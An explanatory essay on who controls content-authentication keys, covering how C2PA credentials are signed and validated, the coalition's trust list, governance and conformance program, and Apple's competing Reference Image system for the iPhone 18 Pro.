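# Who Should Control the Keys to Content Authentication

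## How a photograph is signed, and who decides whether the signature counts

Content authentication means attaching to a photograph, video or sound recording a record of its origin that anyone can check with software. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Its record, called a Content Credential or manifest, is a signed account of how the file was made and what has changed in it since. Some cameras from Leica, Nikon and Canon write these records, as do Google's Pixel 10 phones, Adobe's editing programs and some AI image generators. Each signature is made with a secret number called a signing key. Someone has to hold these keys, and someone has to decide whose signatures a checking program will accept.

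Interest in content authentication grew as AI images became more realistic. Live, interactive deepfakes were still a future prospect in 2022, according to Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study. One person can now make convincing pictures of events, people and documents in quantities that strain both human judgment and existing forensic tools, according to Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. People caught on genuine footage can also dismiss it as a deepfake. WITNESS, a group that helps people film human rights abuses, described this as a growing tactic in 2020, in *Launch of the Content Authenticity Initiative White Paper*. Detection programs have to keep up with every improvement in the generators, and Young and colleagues expect attention to return to certifying what a camera recorded.

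Non-profit groups did much of the early work. *Introducing InformaCam* (harlo, 2012) presented a phone app that the Guardian Project, a developer of privacy software, was building with WITNESS and the International Bar Association for footage that might be used in court. The app logged location, compass bearing, light readings and nearby phone masts with each picture, and signed the bundle with the user's private key. Nieman Lab reported that the project had $320,000 in Knight Foundation funding. The industry's effort began with Adobe's *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2019), which named The New York Times Company and Twitter as partners, while Microsoft and the BBC led a parallel scheme for news called Project Origin. In February 2021, Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded C2PA to merge the technical work of the two (C2PA, 2021). C2PA published its first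 specification in 2022, and Leica released the first consumer camera to use it, the M11-P, in October 2023.

### From shutter to screen

Suppose an agency photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a C2PA camera. As the camera writes the file, it computes a hash of the image, which is a number of fixed length calculated from the image's bytes. SHA-256, one of three hash functions that C2PA allows, returns 256 bits for an input of any size. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing one pixel gives an entirely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second picture with the same hash, so the hash can stand in for the picture.

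The camera then assembles its statements about the image, which C2PA calls assertions. They include the camera model, the date and time, perhaps the location, a thumbnail, and a field that distinguishes a camera capture from a screen capture or an AI-generated picture. C2PA (2025) counts twenty standard kinds of assertion, two of which are compulsory. One is a list of actions, which at this stage contains only "created". The other, called the "hard binding", is the hash of the image, which ties the record to this file alone.

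Next comes the signature. Write *H* for the hash function and *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ for the assertions. The camera hashes each assertion and lists the results in a structure called the claim:

*C* = [*H*(*A*₁), …, *H*(*A*ₙ)]

It signs the claim *C* with its secret signing key *sk*, producing a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *C*). Every signing key has a matching public key, *pk*. Anyone with *pk* can check that *s* is a valid signature for *C*, but producing a valid signature requires *sk*.

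The layers matter because a forger has to get through all of them. If someone paints out a car in the flooded street, the image no longer matches the hash in the hard binding. The forger can replace the hash, but then that assertion no longer matches its entry in the claim. Correcting the entry changes the claim, so the old signature is no longer valid, and making a new one requires the key.

A signature alone shows only that the holder of some key signed the file, and anybody with a laptop can generate a pair of keys in a second. To identify the holder, the file needs a certificate, which is a signed statement, issued by a certificate authority, that a given public key belongs to a given product or organisation. *Content provenance and authentication for trusted content with C2PA* (Hoffmann, Arcidiacono and colleagues, 2025), a report from the European Broadcasting Union, describes the authority's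 job as checking the applicant's real-world identity before issuing a certificate. The authority signs with its own key, which a higher authority certifies in turn, and the chain continues up to a certificate that no higher authority vouches for.

The camera stores its own certificate and all the intermediate ones in the file. C2PA's *Content Credentials* technical specification (May 2025) states that the top certificate should be left out, because the checking software is supposed to have its own copy already. A forger can invent an authority, give it any name, and issue a complete and mathematically valid chain of certificates beneath it. Nothing in the file would distinguish that chain from a real one, so the software has to get the top certificate from somewhere else.

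Whether a signature counts depends on the trust list, the set of authorities whose certificates a checking tool accepts. C2PA maintains the main one. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, a product that conforms to the C2PA standard must sign with a certificate that traces back to an authority on the list, and a conforming checking tool must consult the list when it examines a file.

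Time-stamping authorities are on a separate list. Certificates expire, and a credential on its own expires with its certificate. To prevent this, the camera or a later program can send a hash to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed statement that the signature existed at that moment. A checking tool can then confirm, even years later, that the certificate was valid at signing. A camera without a connection cannot get the stamp immediately, but C2PA allows someone to add it later if the certificate has not yet expired.

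At the agency, a picture editor crops the photograph of the flooded street and lightens the sky. The edited file has a new hash, which doesn't match the camera's credential. The editing program therefore writes a second credential, which records the crop and the lightening and includes the camera's credential as an "ingredient", and signs it with its own key. Only the newest credential has to match the file the reader receives. When the picture is published, the outermost signature usually belongs to an editing program or a publisher, with the camera's signature somewhere beneath it.

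Screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes strip the signed record from a photograph, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which calls a credential "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent". If the record survives, the last step is for software called a validator to check it. The validator recomputes the hashes, tests the signature against the public key in the certificate, follows the certificate chain to the top, checks whether the top is on the trust list, and reports a result.

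### Well-formed, valid, trusted

C2PA defines three results for a credential. It is well-formed if the software can read it and its structure follows the rules. It is valid if it is well-formed and passes the cryptographic checks. It is trusted if it is valid and the signer's certificate leads up to an authority on the list. docs.rs' *c2pa 0.80.2*, the documentation of an open-source library for handling credentials, defines the last two in nearly the same way, although the library reports only "Invalid", "Valid" and "Trusted". A separate test checks whether the picture still matches its credential, and C2PA calls the file a valid asset if the bytes covered by the hard binding have not changed.

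Only the trusted verdict depends on the trust list. Let *m* be a credential, *r*(*m*) the authority at the top of its chain, and *L* the list that a validator uses. Leaving aside some rules about the format and purpose of certificates,

Trusted(*m*, *L*) holds if Valid(*m*) holds and *r*(*m*) is in *L*.

Two validators will give different verdicts on the photograph of the flooded street if their trust lists differ only in whether they include the authority that issued the outermost signer's certificate. Both read the same bytes, compute the same hashes and find the signature sound, but the validator that lists the authority reports "trusted" and the other reports only "valid". If the authority is later removed from the first validator's list, that validator will also report only "valid", even though the photograph hasn't changed.

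In its early years C2PA relied on an interim trust list, which it froze on 1 January 2026 in favour of the official one. The public Verify website kept using the interim list after that, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative. The site displayed the certificate owner's name and the time of signing for known signers, and a notice for all others. A picture from a product whose certificate was covered only by the official list would therefore have triggered the notice on Verify but appeared as trusted in a tool that had switched to it.

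Users can in principle change the trust lists in their software. The specification recommends that validators let people add their own authorities. It also permits a private "address book" of individual signers whom the user knows by some other route, which a newsroom could fill with its regular contributors' certificates. It forbids makers to ship a validator with names already in that book. Few readers will probably ever open the settings page, so most people will use only the default list.

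Readers see a label, which may not preserve the distinctions between the three verdicts. Hoffmann and colleagues describe four levels of detail in C2PA's design guidance: a small icon showing that a credential is present and the result of checking it, a short summary, a fuller history, and a forensic tool for investigators. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* cites an example in the guidance for version 2.0 in which a step in a picture's history appears as "invalid" either because someone has maliciously altered the record or because an untrusted entity signed it. An intact credential from an unlisted signer would look to the reader like evidence of tampering. The same study found that one early adopter displays a credential's contents only if the signer's authority is on C2PA's list.

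These choices affect how much people trust content. Hoffmann and colleagues report that in a BBC trial with about 1,200 participants, 83% said they trusted a piece of content more after seeing its provenance information. The participants were volunteers, which probably raised the figure. The trial relied on their own reports of trust and did not measure whether they got better at telling true pictures from false ones.

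### What the signature proves

A trusted credential shows that whoever controls a particular key signed the record and that the protected bytes have not changed since, though both claims need careful interpretation.

The signer is usually a product. C2PA removed "identified humans" from its core specification in January 2024, according to the World Privacy Forum, and tying a picture to a named photographer or organisation now requires an optional addition, the identity assertion. A manufacturer can also leave some of the file's bytes out of the hash. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the GPS location in a Pixel 10 Pro photograph, and a conforming validator displayed the false location without any warning. The phone leaves that field unprotected so that people can remove it for privacy.

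A signature does not show whether a photographed event was genuine, because a camera signs a staged rescue in the flooded street exactly as it signs a real one. The hash of the image also does not cover the headline or caption that a website prints beside it, so a publisher can run a properly signed picture of last year's flood as news of this year's. The World Privacy Forum describes a media company that announced a video check using Content Credentials, then had to publish a correction because a social media user had cut parts of an older, unrelated video into the footage it had "verified". The cryptography presumably worked, but the company had misjudged the footage, and a signature could only record that the judgment was the company's.

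Supporters and critics of the standard agree about this limit. C2PA says it does not judge whether provenance information is true, and Young and colleagues write that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. But the term "authenticity" is used loosely. C2PA's glossary defines it as a set of facts that software can verify as free from tampering. Golaszewski and colleagues use it to mean that the content truthfully represents events, which is closer to how most people would read the coalition's name. They also complain that promotional material has sometimes overstated what a credential delivers.

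If a credential is worth as much as its signer, a great deal turns on who decides which signers to recognise.

### Five powers

People who argue over control of "the keys" are often arguing about different powers. There are at least five, and cryptography doesn't require the same party to hold them all.

| Power | What its holder can do | Usual holder for a C2PA photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Holding signing keys | Sign any file, honest or not | The maker of the camera, program or online service |
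| Issuing certificates | Attach a recognised name to a key, or refuse to | Certificate authorities |
| Keeping the trust list | Decide which authorities' signers count as trusted | C2PA, with additions by makers and users of validators |
| Revoking | Withdraw trust before a certificate would have expired | The authority that issued the certificate |
| Deciding display and ranking | Choose what viewers see of the result, and whether it affects a picture's reach | Platforms, news sites and makers of validators |

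Holding a signing key is the most direct of these, since whoever can use the key can sign an AI image as a photograph. InformaCam left the key with the person holding the phone. A C2PA camera contains a key that its owner normally never sees and must rely on the manufacturer to protect. Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline camera cannot support high-confidence results without a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of the hardware that keeps the key from the rest of the device. Manufacturers can also work outside C2PA, and Apple introduced a separate system in September 2026.

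Certificate authorities have less power than their name suggests. A manufacturer that cannot get a certificate from a listed authority can still sign its pictures, and they can still come out as valid, but they will not be trusted unless someone adds the manufacturer's own authority to a list. Certificate authorities also grade the products they certify. Under the scheme C2PA described in 2025, the authority looks at how a product protects its key and its data, then assigns a security level that is recorded in the certificate.

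C2PA set up its own trust list instead of borrowing an existing one, such as the lists of authorities that web browsers have long used for secure websites or the one Adobe keeps for signed documents. Its reason was that provenance is a different problem, in which it is important that only trusted entities can issue credentials. That made governance of the list an issue from the start. In 2020 WITNESS, which had co-written the white paper for Adobe's initiative and broadly approved of the design, observed that the governance of the list was "as yet undefined" and asked for room on it for open-source and non-commercial projects. C2PA has since tied admission to a conformance program, its process for approving products and authorities. Under the specification, a validator's list "shall include, but need not be limited to" C2PA's own. On that wording, a dissenting news organisation could build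 a conforming validator that accepts additional authorities, but not one that leaves out any on C2PA's list.

The certificate authority runs an online service that reports whether a certificate has been revoked. The camera or editing program should fetch that report when it signs and store it in the credential. A validator may also query the service later. C2PA makes this query optional because it can reveal to an observer which picture somebody is examining, so a revocation does not reach every validator. If a trusted timestamp places the signature before the date of revocation, the signature remains valid. If the picture has no timestamp and the validator finds that the certificate has been revoked, the specification requires it to reject the claim, even if the picture was taken before the revocation. This is most likely to affect photographers who work without a connection, unless they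 add a timestamp later.

C2PA publishes guidance on how to display credentials, but the people who run a website or app decide what viewers see. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to forensic investigators. A platform could adopt that policy overnight and change what millions of people see without changing any key, certificate or list of approved authorities. It could also discard credentials on upload, and then C2PA's choice of authorities would make no difference to its users. Platforms can also use the results in decisions that viewers never see. According to the World Privacy Forum, one early adopter already uses C2PA signals in enforcing its advertising policies.

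## The case for an industry coalition that keeps one shared trust list

The first argument for C2PA's list is that it saves companies from each having to vet every certificate authority. Suppose twenty authorities serve the makers of cameras and editing programs, and fifty companies make software for checking credentials. If each of the fifty vetted every authority, they would need a thousand reviews in total. They would also disagree, so a picture that one news site showed as trusted could get a warning on another. With a shared list, one body carries out twenty reviews and everyone else relies on them. A photographer could then shoot on a Sony camera, edit in Adobe's software and post to TikTok without the three companies needing agreements with one another.

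The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares the arrangement to the Bluetooth and Wi-Fi programs, which test whether devices from competing manufacturers work together. The comparison is fair for compatibility, but while a laptop owner soon notices when the Wi-Fi doesn't work, a reader looking at a trusted photograph cannot tell that a forger has stolen the camera's key. C2PA therefore has to check security as well, and much of the case for it depends on doing this better than the organizations that run older lists would.

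A validator accepts signers from every authority on its list, so one careless authority can let forgers in. Until the end of 2025, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate*, a developer could buy a certificate from any authority and ask for a place on the interim list. An email-signing certificate qualified and was usually the cheapest choice, but an authority that sells email certificates has no reason to ask how a camera protects its key. According to *C2PA & CAWG* (Perry and Scouten, 2025), a presentation by a governance consultant and an Adobe engineer, C2PA gave its certificates their own purpose code in July 2025, so they no longer double as certificates for anything else.

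C2PA also maintains that its list is based on signers' security, not on their content. The program's risk assessment supports this. Perry and Scouten list six threats, none of which concerns what a picture shows: a stolen signing key, misuse of the signing software, a break-in at the servers that host it, interception of traffic between trusted parties, an impostor applying for a certificate as an approved product, and tampering with a file or its assertions during creation. The core standard also leaves out the names of photographers and publishers, so C2PA can approve a camera without knowing anything about its users.

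C2PA's *FAQs* state that anyone can use the specification without paying a licence fee or joining the coalition. Competitors might otherwise hesitate to build on a standard whose authors hold patents on it. The Joint Development Foundation, the non-profit under which C2PA operates, backs the promise with a contract. Companies in the technical working group agree to license the patents that the standard needs without royalties, and they remain bound after they leave. A company can exclude a patent by giving notice before C2PA adopts a draft, so the others can at least try to design around it.

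C2PA doesn't require anyone to sign a picture, and under its specification, products should let creators choose what they disclose. But the World Privacy Forum points out that a company can build a tool that overrides C2PA's guidance, so creators may not get that choice. According to C2PA's own study of possible harms, use of the tools "may result in human rights violations" and governments might abuse them. The coalition's case is that an optional system with published rules carries less of this risk than a compulsory one.

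Anyone who finds the shared list too narrow can supplement it with another list. IPTC, a technical standards body for the news industry, keeps its own list of verified news publishers. Its certificate policy excludes any certificate that a software vendor uses to sign for several organisations, because listing it would make all the vendor's customers verified publishers at once. A newsroom can use both lists because IPTC's covers organisations, while C2PA's covers products and the authorities behind them, but it cannot drop authorities from C2PA's list.

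By February 2026, more than 6,000 "members and affiliates" had live applications of Content Credentials, according to C2PA's *News* page. The figure is hard to interpret because the coalition's membership page lists only several hundred organisations and the total is not a count of approved products. Still, no other provenance standard is supported by so many competing companies, and a shared trust list becomes more useful with each company that joins.

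### Eleven seats and a three-quarters vote

The Steering Committee governs the project, including the rules for the trust list. In November 2026 its members were Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the advertising group Publicis, Sony, TikTok and Truepic, according to C2PA's *Membership* page. TikTok, the newest, moved up from general membership in July (C2PA, 2026). Two founders, Intel and Arm, have left the committee. Intel still had a seat when Amazon joined in September 2024 (C2PA, 2024) but is now at the free contributor level, and Arm is a general member.

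| Level | Members, November 2026 | Yearly fee | How an organisation joins | Where it can vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 11 | $35,000 | By invitation | Steering Committee and working groups |
| General | 37 | $5,000 | By application | Working groups |
| Contributor | Several hundred | None | Open to all | Not in formal votes |

A slide deck by C2PA (2025) gives the routes of entry, and the Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025, copy dated 29 October 2025) gives the fees. An earlier version of the agreement put the steering fee at $27,000. Steering and general members must also belong to the Linux Foundation, which collects the money. These sums are trivial for Google or Amazon, so the barrier to a seat is getting an invitation. The fees matter more as a limit on what C2PA can fund. If all 48 paying members pay the listed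 amounts, C2PA receives about $570,000 a year, less a 9% administrative charge. That would not pay for many independent security audits of phones, cameras and cloud services.

The committee tries to decide by consensus, which the October 2025 charter defines as "general agreement and the absence of sustained opposition". The chair judges whether consensus exists. If it doesn't, a proposal needs the votes of at least 75% of active members, with one vote per company. With all eleven active, a proposal needs nine votes, so any three companies can block it. Neither Adobe nor Google could rewrite the rules without support from competitors.

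General members vote earlier, in the working groups that draft the specifications, and the technical group's remit includes establishing "a trust framework". But a draft becomes final only when the Steering Committee approves it, at least 30 days after the working group does. Canon, Nikon, Leica and Fujifilm are general members, so they can help draft the rules for cameras, but Sony is the only traditional camera maker with a vote on the final text.

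The October 2025 charter also narrowed the right of appeal. Under the earlier charter, a written appeal could challenge any Steering Committee decision, and the chair and committee had to consider it in good faith. Now only steering members can appeal the committee's decisions, only over procedural errors and within 30 days, and the chair decides the outcome. The Associated Press and WITNESS are general members, so the charter gives them no formal appeal if the committee approves a rule they think harms journalists. They can appeal over procedure in a working group, but that appeal goes to the same committee.

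### What an applicant has to show

C2PA opened its conformance program in June 2025. According to Trust over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025), the Steering Committee is the governing authority and a Conformance Task Force administers the program, which governs certificate authorities and the makers of products that write or check credentials. The document is a briefing on a talk by Scott Perry, who brought the program its governance model.

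A company submits an expression of interest, then signs a legal agreement with C2PA and fills in an intake form. If its product signs pictures, the company must also submit a document describing the security design. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* lists what that document covers: the product and the outside systems it relies on, how it generates and stores keys, and how it guards against misconfiguration, abuse and attack. Staff assess the application and ask the company questions. If the staff are satisfied, C2PA adds the product to a public list.

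The company then needs a certificate. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* describes this stage at SSL.com, one of the authorities on the official list. The company submits the public key to be certified and a letter from C2PA confirming that the product has passed. SSL.com checks the product and confirms that the business exists and is registered, then issues the certificate. Authorities on the list may issue these certificates only to approved products, so C2PA controls which products may receive certificates as well as which authorities may issue them.

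The authorities have their own rulebook, the Certificate Policy, which covers how they issue certificates and what signers must do with them. To get on the official list, an authority must meet that policy and sign an agreement with C2PA.

Of the two assurance levels, Level 1 has the more flexible requirements. Level 2 requires hardware that protects the key and "dynamic" evidence, meaning proof of the product's security when it requests a certificate. A phone might supply this proof through a signed report from its security chip. C2PA gives a product a maximum level, but the certificate in a particular phone may record a lower one. A picture desk could in principle treat a Level 2 camera differently from a Level 1 app.

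C2PA lets certificate authorities set their own prices. SSL.com offers one Level 1 certificate free for a year, with 10,000 timestamps. When the program launched, C2PA had not yet set fees for it. For a small developer, the main burdens are probably the legal agreement, the security paperwork and, at Level 2, the hardware. SSL.com also verifies business registration, which an informal group of volunteers may not have.

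The biggest weakness is that applicants vouch for themselves. C2PA started with self-assertion, in which a company states that it meets the requirements and supplies supporting documents, because, as Perry said, "we don't have the mechanisms in place to hold organizations accountable". In November 2025 Perry and Scouten described the program as an interim release. The full version would have four assurance levels and independent assessors, and their slide tentatively dated it "2Q2026?". The Content Authenticity Initiative's guide lists only the two original levels. Until outside assessors test the products, companies are listed if C2PA's staff find their accounts of their own security convincing.

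Entries on both C2PA's list of authorities and its list of products can also be revoked, according to Perry and Scouten. That power presumably belongs to the Steering Committee as governing authority, or to the task force acting for it. A company that objects has to rely on its legal agreement with C2PA, which provides for mediation and dispute resolution, according to the Trust over IP briefing. Mediation can settle a dispute over missing paperwork, but if C2PA has removed a competitor of its own members, it is a poor substitute for an appeal to an independent body, because a mediator normally cannot order either side to do anything.

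Losing a place on the list is separate from losing membership of the coalition. The eleven steering companies could expel one of themselves from C2PA if eight of the other ten voted for it, but a company does not need to be a member to have an approved product.

### Retiring the interim list

The move to the official list was the first large test of how C2PA would treat signers who depended on it. The specification had provided for an official trust list since January 2024, but for well over a year C2PA ran what it now calls an "internally maintained & unofficial" one. Developers could ask to be added, but there was no public certificate policy they could use to judge C2PA's decision. C2PA cites such a policy as one of the new list's improvements.

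C2PA stopped adding or updating entries on the old list when it froze the list in January 2026, but existing signers' certificates continued to work until they expired. Under C2PA's transition plan, a picture signed while its certificate was valid will always count as valid "against the legacy trust model". C2PA wanted to push companies towards the newer specification without ordering them to upgrade.

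The promise about old pictures is weaker than it sounds, because validator makers may honour the old list but don't have to. C2PA expects those that do to distinguish it from the official list. A press photograph signed in 2024 could therefore lose its trusted label in some tools, and the photographer can do little about it. The photographer can also do little to get new pictures from the same camera trusted, because the manufacturer has to take the model through the program, obtain a certificate from an authority on the official list, and get it onto cameras people already own. Some manufacturers may decide that an old model is not worth the effort.

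C2PA had good reasons for the change. Security improved, the rules became public, and developers had about seven months between the program's opening and the freeze. But the coalition set the timetable itself, and the change was hardest on the companies that had adopted its standard earliest. Anyone can now look up the authorities on the official list in the Conformance Explorer, an online tool.

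### When the rule-makers sell the products

The obvious objection is that the companies writing the rules also sell the products they govern. Adobe sells editing software, Sony sells cameras, OpenAI runs an image generator, and Meta and TikTok run platforms. Google is in all four businesses if its phones count as cameras. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the body meant to police it, and in this case the industry set up the body itself.

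Capture could happen without a conspiracy. Suppose platforms showed a trust label only for Level 2 products. They could justify the rule on the sound basis that a key in protected hardware is harder to steal. A phone maker with its own security chip would qualify easily, but a volunteer-built camera app for cheap phones might never qualify. The rule would keep out some forgers and some competitors, and an outsider would struggle to show which effect the platforms had wanted.

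Staff from Arm and Google were among the co-chairs of the task force that spent more than a year working out the program's requirements, and in the program's first months Google's Pixel 10 became the first device to reach the highest level. Critics can point to this, but it is weak evidence of favouritism, because a company that invests early in security and helps write the tests would be expected to pass first. It is better evidence that members get a head start, since the charter forbids them to publish a working group's unpublished material without approval, and a company outside the coalition might not see the requirements until they were nearly finished.

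Capture can also make rules too lenient, which is a stronger objection. Companies that sign pictures and sit on the committee have an interest in tests their own products can pass, and none of them gains much from an expensive audit. For example, C2PA's rules already let the Pixel 10 Pro leave its GPS field unprotected, although Google had a privacy reason for this.

C2PA replies that the program is now "risk-based, transparent and unbiased". The certificate policy and security requirements are public, any organisation that meets them can apply, and several authorities compete to issue certificates. Membership is free at the contributor level, which lets a small company follow at least some of the drafting. The committee's members are also rivals, and opposition from three companies is enough to block a rule that, for example, favoured Google's phones at the expense of Sony's cameras.

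This is a good answer to the complaint about secrecy, which was a strong one before mid-2025. A rejected applicant can now compare the decision with written criteria, and a journalist can look up who has been approved. But this only partly addresses the fear of exclusion. The public lists omit companies that C2PA turned down or that gave up halfway, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the staff apply the criteria evenly.

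Rivalry between members helps guard against rules that divide the committee, but it does little about rules that suit all eleven members, such as a cheap form of self-assessment or a security requirement that every large company can afford. The groups most likely to object to such rules have few votes or none. The BBC is the only news organisation on the committee. Agence France-Presse, the German press agency dpa and the New York Times are contributors, so they cannot vote formally. WITNESS, which has called for outside oversight, can vote in working groups but not on the final text.

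Independent assessors would answer the charge of leniency better than anything C2PA has done so far, if someone other than the applicant chose them. But even a strict assessor would apply the requirements the committee writes.

The best argument for the coalition is that everyone relies on the same list, but that depends on everyone joining. In May 2025, Perry described its membership as "all of the major tech companies except Apple".

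## The case for leaving the keys with the device maker

When Apple added photo authentication to the iPhone in September 2026, it built its own system instead of adopting C2PA's. Apple designs the camera sensor, certifies it, runs the servers that process the picture, and signs the result. The argument for this arrangement is that authentication tends to fail where one company's work meets another's. A forger who can't break a sensor may still feed false data to the software that reads it, take over the phone's operating system, or get a certificate from a careless authority. A company that makes the sensor, the chip and the software can design them together to close those gaps. It also knows which devices are real because it built them, whereas C2PA's staff rely largely on what applicants tell them. If false pictures do get through, the public knows which company to blame.

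Apple (2026) made this argument in *Apple Reference Image*, a technical account published on 15 September. Apple calls itself "uniquely positioned" to authenticate images because it controls the iPhone's hardware and runs Private Cloud Compute, a cloud service designed so that even Apple cannot see the data it processes. Apple sets three requirements. "Semantic authenticity" means that a finished image must faithfully show what the sensor captured, and that the public can verify the processing in between. "Resilience to compromise" means that an image should stay trustworthy even if someone tampers with the sensor or jailbreaks the phone, and that Apple can revoke any fake that gets through. "Privacy preservation" means that an outside observer cannot tell whether two images came from the same device, and that nobody, including Apple, sees the contents during processing. Apple believes no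 other commercial system meets all three requirements.

### Making the negative

Gregory (2026) writes in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that each sensor generates its own pair of keys on the factory line and never releases the private one. Apple certifies only the public key, so someone who broke into its factory records could not steal the sensors' private keys. Sam Gregory worked on early capture apps with colleagues at WITNESS and later helped write C2PA's guiding principles, and Apple briefed him before the launch.

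The photographer has to turn on Reference mode before taking the picture. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026), a report on a privacy notice in a test version of the software, states that Apple cannot authenticate pictures taken in any other mode. For now the mode works only with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max.

Suppose a photographer takes one of these phones to the flooded street and uses Reference mode. The phone restarts the sensor in a strict state that stops the sensor's own firmware from changing pixels. Each point on a typical colour sensor records only one colour, and software normally estimates the other two, a step called demosaicing. In Reference mode the sensor skips demosaicing, tone adjustment and compression, and signs the raw readings immediately. If malicious software on the phone then alters a pixel, the signature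 no longer matches.

Some information about the picture, such as the digital zoom and the focal length, comes from outside the sensor. The phone's security chip signs those values separately, and they cannot affect the pixels. A factory record lets Apple confirm that the sensor and the security chip belong to the same phone. Gregory notes with approval that the system doesn't collect the phone's location as evidence.

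Apple also avoids relying on the phone's clock, which its owner can change. The phone regularly requests a signed time token from Apple's timestamp service and keeps the latest one. The sensor signs that token together with the pixels. After the capture, the phone requests another. If the first token carries the time *a*, the second carries the time *b*, and the photographer pressed the shutter at time *t*, then

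*a* ≤ *t* ≤ *b*.

The lower bound holds because nobody could have had the first token before Apple issued it. The upper bound holds if Apple issues the second token for data that already exist, as in ordinary timestamping. A C2PA timestamp on its own gives only an upper bound.

Phones get a fresh token every 15 minutes on average, so the interval is usually short for a photographer with a connection. If the photographer loses the signal at 9:00, takes the picture at 13:00 and gets the signal back at 15:00, the interval starts between about 8:45 and 9:00 and ends just after 15:00. Staying offline widens the interval, but it still includes the time the picture was taken. Someone trying to pass off a photo of last year's flood as today's could delay the second token until today, but the first would still carry last year's date.

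Apple calls the resulting bundle of raw pixels, signatures and time bounds a "secure digital negative". It stays on the phone until the photographer decides to use it.

### Developing it in Apple's cloud

To turn the negative into a viewable picture, the phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute. The servers check the signatures, confirm that the sensor and the phone belong together, and do the demosaicing, tone adjustment and compression that the camera left out. Apple's signing service then signs the reference image.

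The photographer gets an ordinary photo, which anyone can edit, and a reference image, which shows what the sensor recorded. The Photos app displays them side by side. If an editor paints a car out of the flooded street, the car still appears in the reference image. A C2PA credential would instead list the editing steps, as reported by the editing program. Apple's method doesn't require anyone to trust that program, but viewers have to spot the differences by eye and aren't told who made a change or why.

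Readers of MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) asked why the picture has to leave the phone. Apple says that someone who had taken over the phone could interfere with processing done there. The upload also makes the pictures anonymous to outsiders, because the servers replace the negative's device-specific signatures with an Apple signature that is the same for every reference image. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Apple's Verified Photography System* that the system can also verify that several pictures came from the same iPhone. One of his readers pointed out that Apple promises the opposite.

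The picture becomes anonymous only after it has gone through the cloud. Another of Schneier's readers quoted Apple's warning that a Reference mode photo shared before development may include the phone's serial number, and the full frame even if the photographer had zoomed in. A source hurrying to send pictures to a newspaper could easily share them before they are developed.

After development, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and erases it 30 days later unless the user restores it. Erasing it protects photographers whose phones are later searched, but it also destroys the sensor's signature, which a court might want to examine if it doubted Apple's.

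Apple itself can still link the pictures. According to the beta notice described by MacRumors, Apple receives sensor data, a hash of the photo and the assessment result, but not the photo itself. In a passage Schneier quotes, Apple explains that its revocation service must keep a private record of which photo IDs belong to which sensors. So the promise that nobody can link two reference images applies only to outside observers, and it depends on Apple protecting that record.

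### Revoking a picture or a sensor

Apple can revoke a single photo or every photo from one sensor, and it can refuse to authenticate new pictures from a sensor it suspects. Viewers' devices hold their own copy of the revocation list, so someone can check a leaked photograph without revealing to Apple or anyone else which one it is. This protects privacy better than C2PA's online query, though a device with an old list will presumably miss the latest revocations.

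Apple can also revoke a sensor's past authentications as well as its future ones, whereas a trusted timestamp protects C2PA pictures made before a revocation. Revoking past authentications is the right response if a forger tampered with the sensor months before anyone noticed, because the earlier pictures are suspect too. But a single mistaken revocation could invalidate a year of an honest photographer's evidence.

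Some of these decisions will depend on an AI model. As Gregory describes it, the model scores each picture's raw data on whether it has the physical characteristics of an Apple sensor, and Apple keeps a running score for each camera. If a camera's pictures drift too far from what its sensor should produce, Apple can revoke all of them. The model's score is a judgment of probability, unlike a signature check, which a picture either passes or fails. If ten million people used Reference mode and the model wrongly rejected one genuine sensor in 100,000, a hundred people would lose all their reference images.

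Apple keeps the workings of the model private. Gregory calls this "a defensible position" because a forger who knew how it works could design fakes that pass. That is probably right, but a photographer who loses a year's pictures cannot examine the model that flagged them, and outsiders will struggle to estimate how often it makes mistakes.

### Apple's complaint about C2PA, and the Pixel

Apple's strongest criticism of C2PA concerns when pictures are signed. Earlier systems sign a picture only after the camera's software has processed it. An attacker who injects false pixels between the sensor and the signing step, or who controls the operating system, can therefore get a fake signed with a genuine key. C2PA's Level 2 requirements make the attack harder, but a device with a well-guarded key will still sign false pixels if they reach the signing step. Signing at the sensor removes this opportunity,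 and Gregory considers Apple's method the most reliable yet for showing what a camera captured.

Apple also objects that a failure anywhere in the editing chain can undermine a C2PA picture in a way the viewer can't detect. The objection is fair when an editing program misreports its own edits. Such a failure is less of a problem when the chain still contains the camera's credential and the viewer can get the original file, because the viewer can then make the same comparison that Apple offers.

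The complaint about privacy is weaker. The signer of a C2PA picture is usually a product, although Apple claims, in the passage that Schneier quotes, that other industry systems "require a photographer or institution to vouch for an image using their own credentials". Apple is right that a camera can reveal its owner if it uses the same certificate for every picture, because anyone can see which pictures share it. But a device maker can solve this while still using C2PA.

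Google's security team explained in September 2025 that the Pixel 10 uses each key and certificate for only one picture. Google runs the certificate authority that issues the certificates. The authority checks a signed report from the phone's security hardware to confirm that a request comes from a genuine phone. Google says it does not log the network addresses of phones that request certificates. The phone can also create trusted timestamps offline.

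Both companies make it hard for outsiders to link two pictures from the same phone, but users have to trust each company's handling of its own records. Apple keeps a record that links pictures to sensors and promises to guard it, while Google promises not to keep logs that would allow such a link. If Google keeps its promise, its approach is safer against later theft or government demands for the record. Apple's approach makes it possible to find and revoke every fake from a compromised sensor.

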